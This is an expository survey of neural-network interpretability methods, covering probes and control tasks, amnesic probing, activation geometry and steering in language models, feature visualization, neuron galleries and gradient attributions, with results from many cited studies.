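A property is decodable from a layer if some probe of a stated kind, trained on labelled examples, predicts it on new examples better than guessing from how common each label is. This is an association between the activations and the property, and it depends on the kind of probe. A model uses the information for a given output if changing the part of the activations that carries it, and leaving the rest alone, changes that output. That is a claim about the effect of an intervention, and it may hold for one output but not another.

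In the earlier example of network A, the activation h₂ holds the input x₂ exactly, but the output ignores it.

Conversely, a model may use information even when a linear probe for it gives a weak result. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a later layer outputs 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. A linear regression probe for whether they match explains none of the variation, because neither activation is correlated with matching. The best straight boundary classifies only three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe with a hidden layer can get all four right. The layer lacks the information only if no probe of any kind could beat guessing.

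*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The program uses the data at every step, but nobody without the key can practically read it from the program's internal state.

### How researchers train and check a probe

Researchers fit a probe to the activations for some of their labelled examples, leaving the model unchanged, and then test it on the rest. For a numerical property, a common linear probe minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖². Each row of A holds the activations for one example, Y holds the true values, and W holds the probe's weights. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

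As with random BERT, a probe can succeed on new examples just by recognising words. If "cat" is a noun in the training sentences, the probe can label it correctly in new ones, even if the model represents nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

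| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest one learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

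Other researchers questioned or adapted the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the representations. A complicated probe makes the message longer, so the measure penalises memorising without the hand-tuning that selective probes needed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels. Its probe obtains the labels by prompting a language model, and it reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

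Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around whatever shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, which shows that they had detected more than position.

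Even a good control task does not test whether the model uses the information.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses information about a property by deleting that information and measuring the damage to the model's predictions. They trained a linear probe to read the property from BERT's representations, then deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated both steps with new probes until a probe did no better than always choosing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered representations to the layer that predicts words.

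The repetition matters because a model can store the same property along many directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

Deleting any directions may make the model's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

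| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
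| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that can be decoded from a layer but is not used there. Probes predict them much better than chance, yet deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT may still have used it in earlier layers.

The result for broad parts of speech is good evidence that BERT uses them, because deleting them did far more damage than deleting random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall in accuracy from 94% to 7% suggests, because the procedure deleted up to 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage.

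In these tests, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, it predicted about 57% of them correctly. Deleting information about broad parts of speech reduced this to 33%, compared with 55% when information was deleted at random. For grammatical relations, targeted and random deletion both reduced accuracy to 4.67%, so this version of the test provided no evidence that BERT used information about them.

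Deleting a property can also delete whatever is correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels again and retrained the next layer. This restored BERT's accuracy for most properties when it could see the words, but not for grammatical relations. The deletion removes only what a linear probe can find, so a property stored in a form like the matching activations could survive it.

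Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by deleting the property. Six properties are too few to show that the two are generally unrelated, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can read accurately.

### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) showed in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that a place's location can be decoded from a model's activations. They ran Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights on the names of 39,585 places, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes on them to predict latitude and longitude. Plotting the predictions for places left out of the probes' training produces a recognisable map of the world.

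For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in coordinates worldwide and 86% within the United States, but only 36% within New York City. Similar probes explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 75% in when news headlines appeared. Probes with a hidden layer did little better, which suggests that most of the readable information is in linear form.

The map's shape still depends partly on the probe. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, a model might represent only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's coordinates from the labels and put every place at the centre of its country. The dots would form a rough world map even though the model did not represent distance or direction.

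To test this explanation, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict those places' positions. For each place, their error measure is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random predictions would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of training. The probe tended to put missing countries in the right direction relative to others but not at the right coordinates. They call this weak evidence that the model represents more than countries, since it might also represent larger regions. When probes predicted when historical figures died, leaving out a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

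These tests show what a probe can read, and Gurnee and Tegmark say that they do not show that the model uses that information. They intervened on individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. In one experiment, they held a "time neuron" in the smallest model at a series of fixed values while the model completed a sentence about when a work was written. This can test whether one neuron affects the dates the model gives, but not whether the model uses the whole map. They conjecture that these representations belong to a larger causal model of the world, but do not claim to have shown this.

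Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened more directly on the geography in GPT-Neo, a smaller language model. They asked it which country a city was in and changed the city's activations at the twelfth layer. Using a probe's gradients, they moved the activations so that the probe's prediction came closer to the city's true coordinates, or went farther away:

- Moving closer raised the share of correct answers by 0.18 percentage points.
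- Moving farther away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

The improvement was statistically reliable but tiny. The large fall is hard to interpret, because moving the activations 80 steps away from the right location may damage much more than geographical information. Replacing one location with another is a more specific test. When the researchers moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, though not enough to change the answer. However, these scores came from a classifier that the researchers had trained on GPT-Neo's last layer, not from GPT-Neo's own predictions. The experiments are evidence that the probed directions have some influence on answers about countries, but not that the model uses an internal map.

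Evidence about spatial relations within a text is mixed too. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports directions for relations such as "left of" and "above". Moving activations along these directions changed the model's answers accordingly, more cleanly for simple relations, and the paper concludes that the model uses them. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) instead describes spatial information as only weakly integrated into decisions. Linear probes explained up to 37–40% of the variation in the middle layers, but much less in the last ones.

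### Prominent features and important features

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether the most visible pattern in a plot of activations matters most to the model's computation, as a reader might reasonably expect. They used models whose tasks they had designed themselves.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to report two features of its input: an easy one that it could compute with a weighted sum, and a hard one that required a complicated nonlinear rule. The network learned both perfectly, even on new inputs, and used the same kind of final calculation for each. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation in activations and the hard one for only about 5%. In a PCA map, the dots group clearly by the easy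 feature, and the hard one has no visible influence.

An easy feature can account for most of the variation in a model's activations without having more influence on the output than a hard one. Suppose one activation is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard feature. If the two features are unrelated and each activation's two values are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total. The next layer can multiply the first activation by one third and the second by 1, which gives both features the same influence.

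Lampinen and colleagues found two main reasons for the imbalance. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the representation. Training the network on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads its variation over more directions. The researchers found similar biases in other types of network, including the transformers that language models are based on.

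The bias also affects comparisons between models. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that computes both an easy and a hard feature. It looks very similar to a network that computes only the easy feature, and very different from one that computes only the hard feature. Two models that look similar in a visualisation may therefore share only their easiest computations.

### Geometry that does not translate into answers

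The gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model outputs can be large. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models written descriptions of technical drawings. The task was to identify how two shapes were related, and the right answer was either one of seven relations, such as parallel or tangent, or no relation. They trained linear probes to read the answer from the activations, and also prompted the models for it.

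They used the macro-F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each kind of relation equal weight. Guessing scores 0.125. The probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, but the models' own answers only between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" in 99.8% of cases. Correcting for such preferences raised the range of the models' scores only to 0.142–0.380.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the decoded directions could control the answers. They took the average difference between the activations for unrelated shapes and those for parallel shapes, and added it at several strengths to the activations of unrelated shapes in three models. At the highest strength, at most 7.0% of answers changed to "parallel". Random directions changed 0.5–8.2% of answers in this way, so the chosen direction did no better.

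In a patching experiment, the researchers disrupted the activations for one shape and then restored the original values at a single layer. Restoring them at layer 4 brought back the probe's original prediction in 75–84% of the cases where the disruption had changed it. The experiment measured the probe's prediction and not the model's answer, so it shows that information from that shape reaches the layer where the probe reads it, but not whether the model uses it afterwards.

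Further training with only 400 labelled examples raised the scores of these three models to 0.637–0.699. Before this training, the models may therefore have had useful information that they could not report, although the training may also have changed the representations. The results show that a probe score would have badly overestimated how well the models answered. Liang and colleagues tested only one answer format and one change of relation, so the models may still use this information in other settings.

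A model may also use a piece of geometry only at certain depths. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, asked three models questions such as which month comes four months after January. They made two kinds of change, one layer at a time:

- **Changing the question:** They shifted the activations of the starting month, for instance by the average difference between "January" and "February".
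- **Changing the answer:** They shifted the activations of the prompt's last token by the average difference between prompts on which the model predicted one month and those on which it predicted another.

They then measured how far the model's preference moved from the old answer to the new one. Changing the question worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the answer worked mainly in the last third. Every layer had organised, decodable geometry, so its presence in a layer was not enough to tell which intervention would work there.

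Haim and McNamee also changed the direction and the length of the vectors separately. In the late layers, changing only the direction at the last token was enough to shift the answer, while changing only the length did almost nothing at any layer. They suggest that this is because the model's final step multiplies the last vector by fixed weights to score each word. Doubling the vector's length doubles every score and leaves the ranking the same. A map that places dots by ordinary distance mixes length with direction, so part of what it shows may have little to do with the predicted word.

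### Moving along a curve

Other experiments give good evidence that models do use some of the shapes researchers find. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters have passed since the last one. The researchers found that it represents this count along a curve in a few dimensions, and they used interventions to support their account of the curve's role.

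Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the idea in another model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it to bring its representation of the character count closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct breaks. The improvement suggests that the curve is connected to the behaviour, but training can also change other parts of a model.

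Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, directly moved activations along a curve. They asked the same Llama model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, which formed a loop in weekday order, and another curve to the model's normal output probabilities.

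The researchers moved the model from one day to another by replacing its activation with 50 successive points along the first curve, then did the same with points along a straight line between the two days. Following the curve moved the probability through the days in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Following the straight line made the probability jump between non-neighbouring days, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day.

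The researchers also tried the reverse, starting with outputs that changed in the normal order and searching for activations that would produce them. The table gives the average distance of the steered outputs from the normal ones (lower is better) and how well the activations from the reverse search matched the original curve (1 is perfect).

| Task | Output distance, curve | Output distance, straight line | Match, reverse search | Match, straight line |
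|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far from normal along the straight line as along the curve. This is strong evidence that the output depends on where the activation lies along the curve. Some of the agreement is unsurprising because the researchers built the curve from average activations for each answer, and an activation typical of "Tuesday" should make the model output "Tuesday". The reverse search is more informative because it did not require the activations to follow the curve, although it was limited to directions from the same PCA.

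Following the curve does not show how the model worked out the answer. The weekday experiment changed layer 28 of 32, by which point the model may already have finished the calculation. Todd and colleagues cite evidence that, when calculating with months, the same Llama model adds the numbers using patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as in ordinary decimal addition, rather than every 12. A circle of months could therefore affect which month the model names even if the model does not use it to add.

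Todd and colleagues also trained the model to sharpen these decimal patterns. Its accuracy on questions about months rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about as high as the 71.9% from ordinary training on correct answers. But when they patched only the sharpened patterns into the original model, accuracy rose to just 37.3%. Patching the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Although the targeted patterns became visibly clearer, the training must have helped partly through changes outside them.

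### Four claims about one shape

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) sets out a standard for claims about the shapes in probe plots. The researchers tested three language models on addition and multiplication, and separated four claims that a probe plot can seem to support at once. For example, a researcher might look for the last digit of the answer in 23 × 17 = 391, which is 1.

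1. **Subspace:** Some set of directions carries information about the digit. The average activations for different digits must differ by more than chance would explain.
2. **Shape:** The activations form a particular shape along those directions, such as a circle or a helix. The shape must fit clearly better than a smooth curve with no repeating pattern.
3. **Ownership:** The shape belongs to this digit and not to a related quantity. Here 3 × 7 = 21 already determines the last digit. The researchers remove the directions for such related quantities, which they list in advance, and fit the shape again. The digit owns the shape only if the shape's advantage over the smooth curve increases.
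4. **Effect on the output:** Replacing the activations along the shape's directions with their average must change the correct answer's score by at least 0.5 more than the same change along random directions.

Without any adjustment to the activations, 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity passed the first test. The researchers repeated the analysis with two adjustments and obtained an ownership result for 1,330 cases in all. Of these, the quantity owned its shape in 19%, and 46 cases (3.5%) passed all four tests.

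Many of these 46 cases are the same quantity at different layers or with different adjustments, so 46 is not a count of the mechanisms in the models. The total also depends on strict thresholds and on the lists of related quantities. The researchers looked only at the last token of the prompt and at problems that the models solved correctly. The ownership test is especially hard to pass for quantities like the last digit, which another quantity on the list completely determines.

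Whether a quantity owned a shape was almost unrelated to whether the model used that shape. Changing the shape affected the output in 41% of the cases where the quantity owned it and in 42% of those where it did not. Removing all the directions the probe had found lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points, while removing only those the shape occupied lowered it by an average of 7.7.

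The last digit of a product failed the ownership test in all 30 cases that gave a result. Removing its shape still lowered the correct answer's score by an average of 0.78 in GPT-J and 0.82 in Pythia, after subtracting the effect of random directions. The score fell by 0.40 in Llama, just below the threshold. A plot of this shape labelled "last digit" would show something that affects the answers of at least two models, but the shape may come from the product of the two last digits, such as the 21 in this example.

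## Pictures and examples of what activates a unit

Galleries of top-activating examples and synthetic images are evidence of what strongly activates a single unit, not of how its activation affects the rest of the network. Suppose two units have the same incoming weights, so they always have the same activation. Later layers use the first to recognise dogs and multiply the second by zero. The units have identical pictures, but the output would change only if the first were removed.

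### Searching for an image

Researchers call the search for a synthetic image activation maximisation. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the goal in roughly this form:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty for images that look unnatural. λ sets how much the penalty counts. The program increases the expression in brackets by gradient ascent, which changes the pixels in many small steps. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 steps for most of its images, which were made from GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception-V1.

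Without a regulariser, the search tends to end in noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing in particular. Olah and colleagues describe three ways to get a legible image:

- **Penalising fine detail:** The program blurs the image at each step or penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. This also suppresses real edges.
- **Transforming the image:** Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly at random, which favours patterns that still activate the unit afterwards.
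- **Using a learned prior:** A second model, trained on natural images, keeps the search close to realistic ones. The results look the most like photographs, but it can be hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the second model.

### Causes and correlates

Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation is worth doing because it isolates what makes a unit fire, whereas a gallery of photographs can also show things that "merely correlate with the causes". For example, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with its fur, so a gallery full of dogs cannot show which of the two makes the unit fire. Optimisation does not have to keep them together, because it changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, and adding a feature that doesn't affect the unit would not raise it.

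The argument holds in a simple invented case. Let x₁ be how visible an eye is and x₂ how visible fur is, each from 0 to 1, and let the unit's activation equal x₁. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in photographs, the gallery shows both eyes and fur. The activation's gradient is (1, 0), so a search that follows it from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0), which is an eye without fur.

If we add a regulariser that penalises unnatural combinations, such as R = (x₁ − x₂)², an eye without fur scores 1 − λ and an eye with fur scores 1. For any positive λ, the best image includes fur, although fur has no effect on the unit. The regulariser brings back the correlation that the search was supposed to remove. Olah and colleagues note that strong regularisation gives more realistic images at the risk of misleading correlations.

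A search can also find one thing that activates a unit and miss others. One synthetic image in *Feature Visualization* seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the researchers searched for several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some of the images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. The gallery broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars.

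The claim about causes is therefore partly right. Each step of the search deliberately changes the input and tracks the effect on the unit, so the final image does make the unit fire. But the image alone does not show which parts of it are responsible, or whether the unit fires for the same reason when the input is a photograph.

### Can people predict the effect of a change?

Someone who knows what causes a unit to fire should be able to predict how covering part of an image will change the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could make such predictions. They took photographs that strongly activated units in Inception-V1 and made two copies of each, covering a 90 × 90 pixel square in a different place on each copy. One square reduced the activation as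 much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

There were five conditions with 50 participants each. Four groups saw nine reference images for the unit, and the fifth saw none:

- synthetic images, made with Olah and colleagues' method
- photographs that strongly activated the unit
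- a mixture of synthetic images and photographs
- photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no reference images

Participants with synthetic images were right 67% of the time (the abstract gives 68%). Those with other kinds of reference image were right 66–67% of the time, and those with no reference images were still right 60% of the time. Every kind of reference image was significantly better than none, but synthetic images were not significantly better than the others.

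People could do fairly well without references because covering the main object usually reduces the activation more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible would have scored 63%. Carelessness does not seem to explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1–6 percentage points higher.

This is good evidence that synthetic images don't give people a much better causal understanding than photographs do. It does not rule out a small advantage, because the margins of error were 3 to 5 points. In an earlier experiment, however, the same group found that photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for predicting which of two pictures would activate a unit more.

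The test measured how much information people could get from an image, which may be less than the image contains. The only change it made to the photographs was to cover part of them with a square of fixed size, which can hide several features at once or only part of the one that matters. All the test photographs were among those that activated the unit most, so the results may not apply to weaker activations. Accuracy varied more between units than between kinds of reference image, and was high for a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black. The test did not measure how the units' activations affected the network's output.

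### An improved method

Fel and colleagues thought the problem was partly image quality, since the 2017 method fills images with fine detail when the network is large and modern. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (magnitude) and a position (phase). Their method, MACO, fixes the strengths at their average values in natural photographs and searches only over the positions, which people mostly rely on to recognise objects.

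They then ran a similar covering test with 174 participants and three image classifiers. The odds of a correct choice (right answers per wrong answer) were about 2.0 times as high with one version of MACO as with no images, and 2.5 times as high with the other. Doubling the odds would take someone who is right 60% of the time without images to 75%. With the 2017 method, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high as with no images, a difference that was not statistically significant.

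Better synthetic images can therefore help people predict the effect of a change. But the units in this test were all in the output layer, where each stands for a known category such as "peacock" or "broccoli". A participant who recognises a peacock in the synthetic image can guess from general knowledge which part of the photograph matters. This would be harder for a unit in the middle of a network. The test also had no group that saw reference photographs, so it cannot show whether MACO is better than a simple gallery of photographs.

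The squares were also in different places in the two experiments. In a pilot study that followed the original procedure, participants with no reference images were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues moved that square onto another object, or another part of the same object. This made the task harder and makes the experiments difficult to compare.

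Fel and colleagues point out that realism also has a drawback, because an image may have to look unnatural to reveal that a unit relies on an irrelevant cue.

### How networks process synthetic images

A synthetic image and a photograph can both activate a unit strongly but by different routes through the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for such differences in Inception-V1. They made synthetic images for units in the last layer, each of which stands for one category, and compared the activations these images produced at every layer with those produced by photographs of the same category.

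On their scale, 1 means that the activations are as similar as those for two photographs of the same category, and 0 means that they are only as similar as those for photographs of different categories. The synthetic images scored about 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the layers and higher only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, a synthetic cat produced activations no closer to those for cat photographs than flowers or aeroplanes did.

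Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs. Differences in the earliest layers might not matter much, since a synthetic cat doesn't need to have the same edges and colours as a real one. But the middle layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects, so a good picture of a cat should activate the units for paws and ears.

The conclusion is still somewhat stronger than the evidence, because the comparison only shows an association. It gives equal weight to all the activations in a layer, including those with no effect on the score for "cat". A synthetic image might activate the few units that affect the score in the same way as a photograph does, but differ in all the others. To test this, researchers would have to change the units' activations and compare how the score changes for each kind of image.

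### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what anyone can learn from such images, even if the search works perfectly. Their theorem is about whether someone who knows only the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations, can predict the unit's activation for other inputs.

Two simple units show why it usually is not. Both take inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

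| Input (x₁, x₂) | Unit C: 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | Unit D: 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For both units, a perfect search finds the maximum at (1, 1) and the minimum at (0, 0), so their synthetic images are the same. Yet x₁ matters nine times as much as x₂ in unit C, and the reverse is true in unit D. The gradient would distinguish the units, but the images don't show it.

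With no further information, one can guess that an activation is halfway between the minimum and the maximum, and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks, no way of reading the images guarantees a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same holds for functions that never decrease as their inputs rise. The images are sufficient for a constant function or a straight line with a single input. Someone who knows in advance that the activation changes slowly enough with the input can at least use the images to tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

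This theorem is about guarantees, so the images can still be useful in typical cases. People in the covering tests learned something from them. Researchers can also make several different images for a unit and look at inputs that activate it only moderately, which gives them more than two data points. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other methods, such as galleries. They also show that someone who controls a network can make its synthetic images unrelated to its behaviour on photographs, so an outside auditor should not rely on them.

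### A BERT neuron with several apparent meanings

Galleries show inputs that people might really give to a model, but the result depends on the collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences from different collections by the activation of neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Each gallery had a clear pattern:

| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
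|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They began with a date and described an event |
| Novels | Someone took an object out of a pocket, coat or case |

A researcher who saw only the Quora questions could easily have called this a neuron for song titles. This case was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated each of several randomly chosen neurons, in each of four collections. Both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with only 14% of sets of ten random sentences. But the patterns changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

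As a control, Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences along random directions in BERT's activations. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of these galleries, about as often as they did for neurons. A coherent gallery for a neuron is therefore no evidence that BERT uses that neuron for anything.

The patterns appear because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. The collections occupy different regions of the vector space, so what these sentences have in common can differ from one collection to another, even along the same direction.

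Some associations do extend over a neuron's whole range. In the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as neuron 275's activation increased. A researcher can check for this by sampling sentences from several collections at every level of activation, rather than reading only the top ten.

### Main roles and downstream effects

Recent evidence about neurons is more encouraging, although it concerns a different kind of neuron. The BERT "neurons" were entries in the model's final vector for a whole sentence. The newer evidence comes from neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token's vector separately. Each of these neurons applies a nonlinear function separately, which makes the model more likely to use individual neurons as units.

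*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits the difference to better tools and newer models.

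The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on the weakest activation that is counted and on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A gallery for this neuron could look like a mixture of unrelated things, although its training history connects them.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested written descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given a description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. This test is fairly easy, since descriptions of features from random networks can also score well. The researchers also tried a harder test, writing new text that should activate the neuron, and their texts made neurons fire more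 strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This method resembles activation maximisation, but uses a description instead of a gradient to guide the search. Because the text is new, success is better evidence that the description captures a cause of the firing and not just a pattern in one collection.

Tigges and colleagues also found that the model depends mostly on strong activations. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the studied activations on each pass, the model's prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. This is a good reason to look at top-activating examples, although the researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

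Even so, a model uses many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token to keep the increase in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This is compatible with the estimate that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test, but a picture of one neuron usually covers a tiny part of what produces a prediction. Sparse autoencoders may not reduce the number of units needed, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

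A neuron's contribution to the output can be simpler than what makes it fire. An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation, which depends on the input, and adds the result to the token's representation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore examined what neurons add. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

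One neuron they studied, in a Llama model, adds "John" for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what makes this neuron fire did not mention "John". Galleries of examples from computing manuals and from religious texts would probably suggest two different meanings, much as with neuron 221, even though the neuron makes the same contribution in both settings.

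In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested such contributions by adding neurons' output vectors to models' activations. This changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The result is evidence of what the vectors can do when added, which may differ from what the neurons do in an ordinary run. They also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A neuron may therefore contribute to the answer "John" even though the model would have given that answer without it.

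## Heat maps over the input

Many heat maps use gradients, which measure the effect of a kind of intervention, changing each pixel or word very slightly. But people reading a heat map usually want to know the effect of a large change, such as whether a classifier would still recognise a dog without its ears. A large change can have a completely different effect from a small one.

### Four calculations for one prediction

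The function f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so the output is 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that behaves this way to illustrate saturation, in which the output has reached a limit and stops responding to its inputs. In the table, removing an input means setting it to 0.

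| Calculation at (1, 1) | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 for each input | How fast does the output change if one input changes very slightly? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | ½ for each input | How much of the rise from f(0, 0) to f(1, 1) comes from each input if both grow together? |
| Removing x₁ or x₂ alone | Output stays at 1 | Does the model need this input when it has the other? |
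| Removing both | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Does the model need at least one of them? |

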